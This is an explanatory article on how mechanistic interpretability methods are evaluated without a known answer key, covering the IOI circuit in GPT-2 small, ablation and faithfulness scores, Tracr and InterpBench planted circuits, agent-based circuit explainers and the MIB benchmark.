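# Evaluating interpretability methods when a model's true mechanism is unknown

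## What an interpretability method claims and why there is usually no answer key

Interpretability is AI research into how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations governed by numbers called weights, which are set by an automatic training process. Mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that looks inside the network, tries to describe this arithmetic in terms a person can follow, such as by saying that one part looks up a fact and another copies a name. Researchers now have many methods for producing such descriptions, but much less agreement on how to tell whether a description is correct, because for almost any model in real use, nobody has a correct description to compare it with.

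There is usually no answer key because developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms that the model learns (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). No answer key exists for any naturally trained model, meaning one that its developers trained only to do its task and in which no evaluator put anything for a method to find.

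### The parts of a transformer

Most of the models in question are transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each position in the text. Every layer adds to the total twice. First its attention heads bring in information from other positions: each head computes how much weight to give each position (researchers say that it "attends" to some tokens more than others) and copies over a transformed version of what it finds there. Then the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of the classic kind) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

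$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. The final vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have added, which is why it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed. From that vector the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token that could come next.

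The most heavily studied example is a small grammar task called indirect object identification (IOI). After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the correct name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the correct name exceeded its logit for the other name by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

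Their explanation is an algorithm with three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They assigned these steps to particular attention heads. "Duplicate token heads" detect that "John" has appeared before. "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John". "Name mover heads" then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Including some supporting heads, the explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 heads.

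### What methods claim

This result combines several claims. The first is that these 26 heads carry out the task, which is a claim about which components matter. Researchers call the components they hold responsible for a task, together with the connections between them, a circuit. The second is that the output of the S-inhibition heads encodes which name is repeated, which is a claim about what an internal quantity represents. Claims of this kind usually concern a feature, most often a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers a component outputs. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, to find candidate features in bulk. The third is a prediction about how the model will behave on sentences nobody has tried. If GPT-2 small works by detecting repetition, a sentence that also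 repeats "Mary" should disrupt its prediction.

Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a chatbot refusing a harmful request. If a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, predicts well whether the model will refuse, this shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations also changes how often the model refuses, then the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. But it still may not be the refusal mechanism, and the effect may disappear on a new kind of jailbreak.

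Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make two distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Information can be present in a network without the network using it. A component can also affect the output without anyone knowing what job it does, because removing components that do quite different jobs can produce the same change. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them. At the highest, the explanation predicts how the model's internals and behaviour respond to changes that were not used to fit the explanation.

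### Why there is no key

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network exactly and change any of them at will, which no neuroscientist or economist can do with a brain or an economy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes these low-level facts as known but opaque. The answer key is missing because researchers don't know which short, intelligible algorithm faithfully summarises those facts, or whether any does.

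A network may solve even a toy problem differently from a sensible programmer, so the programmer's solution can't serve as the answer key. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that had learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2). A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

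More data of the same kind does not always show which explanation is right. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a training set in which every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. One neuron switches on for all of them and makes the model choose a masculine word. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, a bias someone may want to remove. If it detects men, the model is only expressing a gender that the sentence already gives. Telling these explanations apart requires a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor, which the training set does not contain. More generally, Joshi and colleagues say that the experiments someone has run narrow the candidates to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that all fit the results, but do not determine which one is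 correct.

### Three things called ground truth

Researchers who say that a benchmark has "ground truth" may mean different things. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes what in the data determines the correct label from what influences the model's prediction. Mechanistic work also requires ground truth about how the model computes with the information it uses.

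IOI shows how an explanation can fit the data without describing the model's mechanism. In the data, the correct answer is the name that occurs only once. But if the recipient came first in every sentence, as "Mary" does above, a model could score perfectly by repeating the first name in the sentence. An explanation based on the repetition of "John" would then be true of the data but false of the model. (The real IOI sentences use both orders, which blocks this shortcut.) Even if the model does use repetition, it might detect the duplicate name and suppress it, as Wang and colleagues propose, or it might count each name's occurrences and choose the name with a count of one. These are different mechanisms, although they use the same information and give the same answers.

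Evaluators who want an answer key have to create it. One way is to plant a mechanism, which means putting a chosen internal computation into a network and using its design as the key. A compiler can translate a short program directly into transformer weights. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) uses a compiler called Tracr, which labels the parts as it builds them. Training can also push an ordinary network towards a chosen causal structure, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). In both cases the evaluator knows which internal parts are supposed to do what.

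The other way is to train a behaviour, such as an input-output rule or a habit, into a model without specifying how the network should carry it out. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to show some behaviour so that they can test methods on it. In *Pando*, for instance, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer yes or no according to small decision trees, such as a rule that depends on three of ten fields in a form. They know which fields decide the answer, but they explicitly do not claim that the models encode the rule as a decision tree. This answer key is weaker than the first kind because researchers can use it to check a method that names the deciding fields or predicts the next answer, but not one that identifies which heads compute the answer.

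| | What determines the label | What the model uses | How it computes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained model | Known for simple constructed tasks such as IOI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Planted behaviour | Known | Known, as far as the model has learned the rule | Unknown |
| Planted mechanism | Known | Known | Known, as far as the planting succeeded |

### Ablation and interchange interventions

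Most tests of a mechanistic claim involve interfering with the network, whether or not its true mechanism is known. In ablation, for example, researchers replace a component's activation with a value that lacks some of the information it carried, then observe how the output changes. They can choose the replacement value in more than one way.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual output as a rough constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Their reference set kept the IOI sentence patterns but filled them with three unrelated names. The average over these sentences keeps the information that a name stands at this position, but not which name it is or whether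 it has occurred before. Resampling ablation uses the component's activation on one other input, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes that mean and resampling ablation have the advantage of keeping the model closer to its usual range of activations, whereas zeros or random noise can push it well outside that range.

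An interchange intervention performs the same kind of swap for a different purpose. The researcher runs the model on a source input and records some internal values, then runs it on a base input with those values in place of its own. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the base, and as the source the same sentence with Mary doing the giving. If the S-inhibition heads really encode which name is repeated, then moving their output from source to base should make the model treat "Mary" as the repeated name and answer "John". A plain ablation could show only that the answer got worse. Here the hypothesis says in advance what the new answer will be, and most rival accounts of those heads would predict something else. (Many papers use "activation patching" for all of these replacements, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, explain in a footnote; "interchange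 intervention" covers only values that come from another input.)

### The faithfulness score

Ablation also yields the standard mark for a circuit. Keep the circuit, ablate everything outside it, and compare what is left with the full model. This is faithfulness, and Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance, usually as the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer. $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the "empty circuit", the network with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 4 for the full network, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, then $f = (3-0)/(4-0) = 0.75$. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and a score of 1 means it matches the full network's logit difference.

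Subtracting the empty circuit's score removes credit for what the ablated network does anyway. If the empty circuit had scored 1 instead of 0, the same circuit would get $(3-1)/(4-1)$, or about 0.67. The result can also exceed 1. GPT-2 small has "negative name mover heads" that lower the correct name's logit, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the full model. With the empty circuit at 0, a logit difference of 5 would give $5/4$, or 1.25.

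Faithfulness compares outputs, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the circuit is correct. Checking the parts requires an answer key, which would let an evaluator compute precision (the share of connections in the proposed circuit that belong to the true one) and recall (the share of true connections that the proposal includes). Faithfulness alone also puts no limit on size, since the whole network scores 1. Wang and colleagues therefore added tests of minimality, that the circuit contains nothing irrelevant, and completeness, that it leaves out nothing the model uses. Their own circuit did not pass the hardest versions of these tests, partly because GPT-2 small has "backup name mover heads". These heads do little in normal operation but start copying the name once a researcher ablates the regular ones, so the ablation changes the mechanism under study. Miller and colleagues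 found that scores shift with small changes in how one ablates, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that faithfulness can be higher for the worse of two equally large circuits.

### Evidence without a key

For naturally trained models, then, researchers make do with indirect evidence, of four main sorts.

- Causal tests measure how the model's output changes when someone ablates or swaps the parts that an explanation names.
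- Agreement measures whether the same explanation comes back when someone repeats the analysis with another random seed, another sample of inputs or another method.
- Prediction of held-out behaviour measures how much better people or programs foresee the model's outputs, on inputs that played no part in finding the explanation, when they have the explanation than when they do not.
- Controls measure how good a score the method gets where there should be nothing to find, as in a network with random weights.

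The last two are only informative when compared with a baseline. Prediction is compared with the black-box baseline, which is the score someone can reach from the model's inputs and outputs alone. For probes, Barez and colleagues describe a control that involves training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A probe that reaches 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones succeeds mostly because the probe itself can memorise labels.

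## InterpBench: transformers trained to carry a known circuit

The simplest way to plant a mechanism is to write the weights directly instead of training them. The compiler *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does this from short programs written in RASP. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP as a language based on the operations a transformer can carry out.

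### Compiling a program into weights

RASP has two kinds of operation. Elementwise operations compute something at each position separately, roughly as an MLP layer does. Select-aggregate operations choose a set of positions for each position and average some value over them, roughly as an attention head does. The main example in the Tracr work is a program called frac_prevs:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
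prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

At every position, the program outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head using a library of hand-written parts, assigns these to layers so that each operation runs after the ones it depends on, and writes out the weight matrices. For frac_prevs, the circuit consists of the MLP in the first layer, which implements the first line by marking each "x", and one attention head in the second layer, which implements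 the other two lines by averaging the marks. The compiled model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end, because transformers alternate the two, but these do nothing.

A model compiled by Tracr is clearly different from a trained network. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable throughout the network. The frac_prevs model has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for is_x and frac_prevs, so a person can read the algorithm off the activations. Most of the weights are zero. The model also lacks superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, and which researchers believe is common in trained networks. A method could do well on such a model by exploiting these properties.

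Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a linear map that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The frac_prevs model went from 14 dimensions to 6 without getting worse at its task. When they compressed a sorting program, the model was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original (1 would mean they point the same way). The compressed model seemed to store each token's destination as a single number, while the compiled one used a separate dimension for each possible destination. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the model exactly, and accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

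### Training a network to keep the circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, get around this by training a new transformer while checking throughout that each step of the program stays in its assigned place. They start from interchange intervention training (IIT), the method of *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. IIT uses a high-level model $M^H$, here the compiled transformer, and a low-level model $M^L$, the new transformer. An alignment $\Pi$ maps each component $V^H$ of the high-level model to components of the low-level one. In the frac_prevs case, the MLP that marks each "x" maps to the first-layer MLP, and the averaging head maps to a randomly chosen head in the second layer. The loss is

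$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)$$

where $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ is the output of model $M$ after an interchange intervention on component $V$, with base input $b$ and source input $s$. Training pushes the two models to respond in the same way to the same interchange intervention.

The problem is that IIT intervenes only on components in the alignment. Gupta and colleagues discuss a three-node network that should compute $3x+2$, with only one node in the circuit. Suppose that node outputs $3x+2$, the other two output $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three, so its answers are always correct. Running the network on input $b$ but swapping in the circuit node's value from source $s$ gives $3s+2+b-b = 3s+2$, as the high-level model requires. But swapping either of the other nodes on its own changes the answer,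 so nodes outside the circuit also affect the output.

Their fix, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), adds a second loss:

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

Here $V^L$ is a component outside the circuit and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input. This "strictness loss" penalises the network whenever swapping such a component moves the output away from $y_b$.

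One training step for frac_prevs, with "xacx" as the base and "axxx" as the source, could go as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a component of the compiled model, say the MLP that computes is_x, and gives it the value from the source: 0, 1, 1, 1. The compiled model now outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The algorithm makes the same swap in the new transformer and updates the weights to bring its output closer to those numbers.
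2. It picks a component of the new transformer outside the circuit, such as an unused head in the second layer, and swaps in that head's output from the source. The target is still the base's answer of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and the algorithm updates the weights again.
3. It runs the new transformer on the base with no swap and updates the weights a third time, towards the correct answer.

The first and third losses each have a weight of 1. The strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 10 depending on the task, and frac_prevs needed 10.

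Swapping one outside component at a time can miss two components that do the same job. If either is enough on its own, swapping one doesn't change the output, so the loss doesn't increase. The 16 models in the original evaluation were trained this way. For 69 models added later, Gupta and colleagues picked each outside component with 50% probability and swapped all the chosen ones together to discourage this redundancy. They also summed the three losses into a single update, which made training more stable.

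### Did the planting work?

InterpBench has 86 models. According to Gupta and colleagues, 85 implement RASP programs (26 written by GPT-4 and 59 from an existing collection called TracrBench) and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The programs perform tasks such as flagging spam keywords, removing repeated tokens or checking whether a word's length is odd. The models have up to four attention heads per layer, so that some heads can be outside the circuit.

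Training of the 16 main models continued until they scored 100% on two measures on validation data. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the new transformer gives the same output as the compiled one when both undergo the same swap. The second, a strict version of the first, is how often the new transformer's output stays the same when a component outside the circuit is swapped. The later models mostly score between 99.6% and 100%.

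A separate measure is the share of swaps that change the output. Components outside the circuit score at or very near zero in all 16 models, with a maximum of 0.09. Most components inside it score close to 1. Models trained with plain IIT don't show this separation, and neither does GPT-2 small with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. In GPT-2 small, the average effect is 0.028 for components in the circuit and 0.009 for the rest, and some components outside have larger effects than some inside. This comparison excludes the first MLP layer, which changes the output 99.9% of the time and which the hand-made circuit doesn't label as inside or outside. These results are a good reason not to use published circuits as ground truth.

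The planted circuit is also an imperfect answer key. In the model trained on the identity task, which is to repeat the input, at least one component of that circuit has an effect of 0.00. A method that left it out would score lower, even though the component makes no difference to the output.

Mean-ablating single components gives the same clean results as swapping them, but zero-ablating them does not. In the model that compares the fractions of open and closed brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changes the output 75% of the time. The strictness loss allows this because swapping a component that always outputs the same constant changes nothing, even if later layers depend on that constant. Gupta and colleagues note that the result may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", but also that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

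The faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit at once, is even harder to pass. With mean ablation, the 14 classification models keep between 63% and 100% accuracy, but the bracket model falls to 53% and frac_prevs to 0%. This is partly because a numerical answer counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. At a tolerance of 0.25, frac_prevs recovers to 84%, but that is a loose standard for outputs between 0 and 1. So a correct circuit can fail a faithfulness test, and researchers have since used InterpBench circuits to test faithfulness scores.

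### Which methods find the circuit?

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on the 16 models. Four score or select edges, which are the connections from one component's output to another's input, and the fifth selects whole components.

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, actually swaps the value on each edge, and removes the edge if the output barely changes.
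- Subnetwork probing (SP) learns a mask by gradient descent, with a penalty for everything it keeps. Node SP masks components and edge SP masks edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every swap at once, without performing them.
- EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) does the same but averages gradients over several steps, here 10.

The EAP estimate for an edge is roughly

$$(m'_e - m_e)^\top \nabla_{m_e} L$$

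where $m_e$ is what the edge carries on the normal input, $m'_e$ is what it carries on the other input, and $L$ is the loss. This treats the loss as a straight line between the two inputs.

The metric is edge AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the true circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The effect size below is the probability that ACDC's AUROC on a random model is higher than the other method's on a separately chosen random model, so 0.5 means no difference.

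| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beats node SP, although an earlier comparison on a few hand-found and compiled circuits rated them about equal. Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Node SP doesn't choose edges, so the evaluators counted every edge between two components it kept as part of its circuit, including any false ones. ACDC's advantage over edge SP is statistically significant but tiny. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC on these tasks (p = 0.099, 16 models), which doesn't establish their conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC.

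Plain EAP did badly. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training had pushed both intervention accuracies to 100%. If the loss is almost flat around the normal input, EAP's estimate for an edge is close to zero even when swapping that edge would make the answer wrong. EAP-IG also samples gradients further from the normal input, where the loss may be steeper.

A more recent rerun makes EAP's failure look less fundamental. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested the same five methods on 16 cases, 15 from InterpBench and one they trained themselves. EAP-IG had the best median AUROC, and plain EAP's median was just under 0.946. They used different cases and a different procedure for turning scores into circuits, so it isn't clear why EAP did better. The top ranking is also fragile, since ACDC came first when they computed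 the AUROC over all score thresholds instead of ten fixed circuit sizes.

Tan and colleagues also found that InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests. They count 84 RASP models and two IOI models, and excluded 48 of the 84 because their circuits duplicate those of 8 others. Many of the later tasks apply one function to each number separately, such as doubling it or taking its sine, and presumably compile to the same small circuit. One released model was defective. SIIT is also far from reliable. When they used it to train models for 30 more programs, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

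A method can also have a high AUROC but find a poor circuit, because true edges are rare. The median circuit in Tan and colleagues' test set contains 5.7% of the edges. In a model with 1,000 edges, 57 of them true, a method that ranks 57 false edges first and all the true ones next has an AUROC of 0.94, yet its top 57 edges are all wrong. Real methods do better than this but still show the effect. Their graph neural network, trained on known circuits to predict new ones, reached a median AUROC of 0.946. When it could keep no more edges than the true circuit has, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall was 0.462.

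### How realistic are the models?

Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their models resemble naturally trained ones. The first is the distribution of weights. For frac_prevs, they compared histograms of one weight matrix using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from a naturally trained model was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. This comparison shows that SIIT removes the large number of zero weights, but it shows little else, because shuffling the weights in a matrix would destroy its function without changing its histogram.

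The second is more relevant. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated whatever it rejected, and recorded the accuracy that remained. Across five tasks, the correlation with naturally trained models was 0.57 for Tracr models and 0.80 for SIIT models. Plain IIT models scored 0.86, so the strictness loss may make the models somewhat less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a claim. Each naturally trained model was a tiny transformer trained on the same single task, so the test can't show whether SIIT models resemble a language model that performs thousands of tasks with shared components. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate sparse autoencoders, because their models have too few features. Mueller and colleagues, whose benchmark MIB includes an InterpBench-style model, call the tasks relatively simple because people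 designed the circuits by hand.

The defence of such small models is that they provide a "worst-case analysis": if a method can't find the circuit here, it won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model. This would follow if planted models were easier in every way that matters to the method. They are smaller and have less going on, but they may be harder for methods that rely on gradients, if training to perfect intervention accuracy is what flattened the gradients. In that case EAP's poor score would reflect the effects of SIIT, and EAP could still work on a model trained without it. Lindner and colleagues had already warned that some methods might depend on features of real models that compiled ones lack.

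If a method fails on InterpBench, that is a reason to look for the cause. The failure counts against the method in general only if the cause would also be present in naturally trained models. A success shows that the method can find a small circuit when almost nothing else in the network affects the output. Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", which seems right for InterpBench too.

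### From finding components to explaining them

Besides testing whether a method finds the right components, InterpBench can help test whether it explains what each one does, because every component in a circuit corresponds to a line or two of a RASP program. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used this correspondence to build AgenticInterpBench, which covers 84 circuits with 163 components. They left out IOI because a language model may simply remember the published explanation.

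An agent receives the circuit and five input-output examples. For each component, it must choose one of five role labels and write a short description. It must also identify the task the whole circuit performs. The labels are indicator (detects a property of a token), mapper (transforms each position separately), combiner (merges several signals), aggregator (summarises over positions) and router (moves content between positions).

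The agent, HyVE, observes a component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. On the first MLP of frac_prevs, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw that the outputs for "x" differed sharply from those for other tokens, which were nearly identical to one another. It hypothesised that the MLP detects "x", which matches the program. When it swapped activations between "x" and other tokens, the output moved almost all the way to the other answer. Another component, the averaging head, attends equally to all positions so far and averages the marks. One agent wrote that this head attends preferentially to "x" positions, which earned only partial credit even though both accounts give a running fraction.

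Khan and colleagues tested four language models and also used two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade the descriptions and task summaries. They used the lower of the two grades to limit any bias the models had towards their own answers. These grades agreed well with human grades.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
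| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task summaries | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The label scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 attention heads, 32 are aggregators. Labelling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator, without running the model, would therefore get 104 of 163 right, a score of 0.64, which Qwen barely beats.

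Task summaries have a similar weakness, because an agent can often guess the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed workflow. It got as many task summaries right as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it ran a causal intervention on only 15 tasks and never loaded the network on 4. The description score best indicates whether an agent understood the mechanism, and the highest was 0.59.

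Most failures came from testing hypotheses rather than forming them. In a sample of 17 components, the three proprietary models almost always proposed hypotheses that their observations supported. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but about half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis. For instance, showing that the output gets worse without the averaging head does not show how the head weights each position.

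Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using 10 components from a published circuit for adding three numbers. They based the reference answers on their own interventions because there was no known program to check against. Claude described 8 components correctly and got 2 partly right. GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. Gemini, which had the best descriptions and task summaries on the benchmark, got 1 right and 7 wrong.

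This is a single circuit, but the reason for Gemini's errors matters for InterpBench. Several late components in Llama produce output pointing towards the correct answer, yet removing them one at a time hardly affects accuracy. Gemini often treated that output as proof that they caused the answer. Another head looks useless when ablated alone, but carries the third number once two stronger heads are ablated. SIIT trains networks not to have influential components outside the circuit, and its later version also discourages backups, so agents tested on InterpBench rarely encounter either case.

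## MIB: ranking methods on pretrained language models

GPT-2 small and Llama both contain such backups, and neither was built from a known program that could serve as an answer key. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), presented by Mueller and colleagues at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, uses causal tests to rank methods on models like these. It has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method must find the components and connections that carry out a task. In the causal variable track, it must find where a model stores a particular intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Later in 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition on the benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

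### Tasks, models and counterfactual inputs

Both tracks use four tasks:

- IOI, the task of naming the person who receives something.
- Arithmetic, which means adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA). Each question contains its own answer, as in "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?", so the model only has to find the letter next to "pink".
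- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions split into Easy and Challenge.

The causal variable track also includes RAVEL, in which models complete sentences about a city's country, continent or language.

The four pretrained models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model's accuracy on it is at least 75%, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind a skill the model lacks. The circuit track has eleven such pairs, which include Llama-3.1 on every task and GPT-2 small only on IOI.

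Every input comes with a fixed set of counterfactual inputs, so all methods are tested on the same changes. In the circuit track, the counterfactual for an IOI sentence swaps the giver, which makes the other name the right answer. To test a circuit, the evaluators run the model on the original sentence but set everything outside the circuit to its values from the counterfactual. This is a harsher test than mean ablation because the ablated parts of the network favour the wrong name, and the circuit has to outweigh them.

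The benchmark also has private test sets. Researchers develop a method on public data and upload their circuits, which the organisers score on inputs that nobody else has seen. The private IOI set has 1,000 sentences with new names and objects, but the task is the same. The private MCQA set has only 50 questions.

### Scoring circuits at many sizes

Most discovery methods give every edge a score, and the circuit depends on how many edges one keeps. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and draw a curve through the results. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges and $f(C_k)$ is its faithfulness, their two metrics are the areas

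$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

which they approximate by joining the measured points with straight lines. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line where the circuit matches the full model exactly, so 0 is best.

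Take two invented methods, with faithfulness measured at only four sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 0.34 |

For A, the area under the first segment is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, where 0.4 is the average of 0 and 0.8. The other two segments add 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which gives a CPR of 0.85. For CMD, A's distances from 1 are 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the same calculation gives 0.12 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.15.

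B has the better CPR and the worse CMD. With half the edges, its circuit favors the right answer 1.6 times as strongly as the full model does, perhaps because it leaves out components that work against the right answer, like GPT-2 small's negative name mover heads. Leaving them out is fine if the aim is to find the parts that make a model good at a task, but it is a fault if the aim is to explain what the model does, since those components are part of that.

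Mueller and colleagues compute the two metrics on different circuits. For CPR, they keep the edges with the highest scores, which help the right answer most, while for CMD they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. This is how EAP-IG-inputs, a version of EAP-IG, can have both a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for Gemma-2 on IOI.

Both areas, CPR and CMD, give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges get half the weight, and those with less than 1% get only a hundredth, although small circuits are the ones a person might hope to understand. A method whose circuits were useless at 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.014, among the best in the benchmark. A method whose circuits did nothing at any size up to 50% would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the last line segment rises to the full model's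 score of 1. Random circuits score close to this, with CPRs between 0.25 and 0.32 and CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75.

### Which circuit methods do best

Mueller and colleagues tested several variants of attribution patching and a few alternatives. Exact edge activation patching swaps one edge at a time and measures the effect, which EAP only estimates. Node attribution patching (NAP) makes the same kind of estimate as EAP, but for individual neurons instead of edges. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent. Information flow routes (IFR) keeps an edge if the sender's output is similar to the receiver's input, without any intervention.

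EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both metrics. This version of EAP-IG interpolates between the original and counterfactual inputs and runs the network on each interpolated input. Its CMD ranges from 0.00 to 0.22 across the eleven pairs. Plain EAP with counterfactual inputs is often close behind. It is slightly better on ARC Challenge (0.18 against 0.22) but much worse on IOI in Qwen (0.15 against 0.02). These figures come from the public test data. On the private data, the CMD of EAP-IG-inputs differs by at most 0.01 on any pair, but its CPR is less stable, falling from 0.98 to 0.31 on ARC Challenge.

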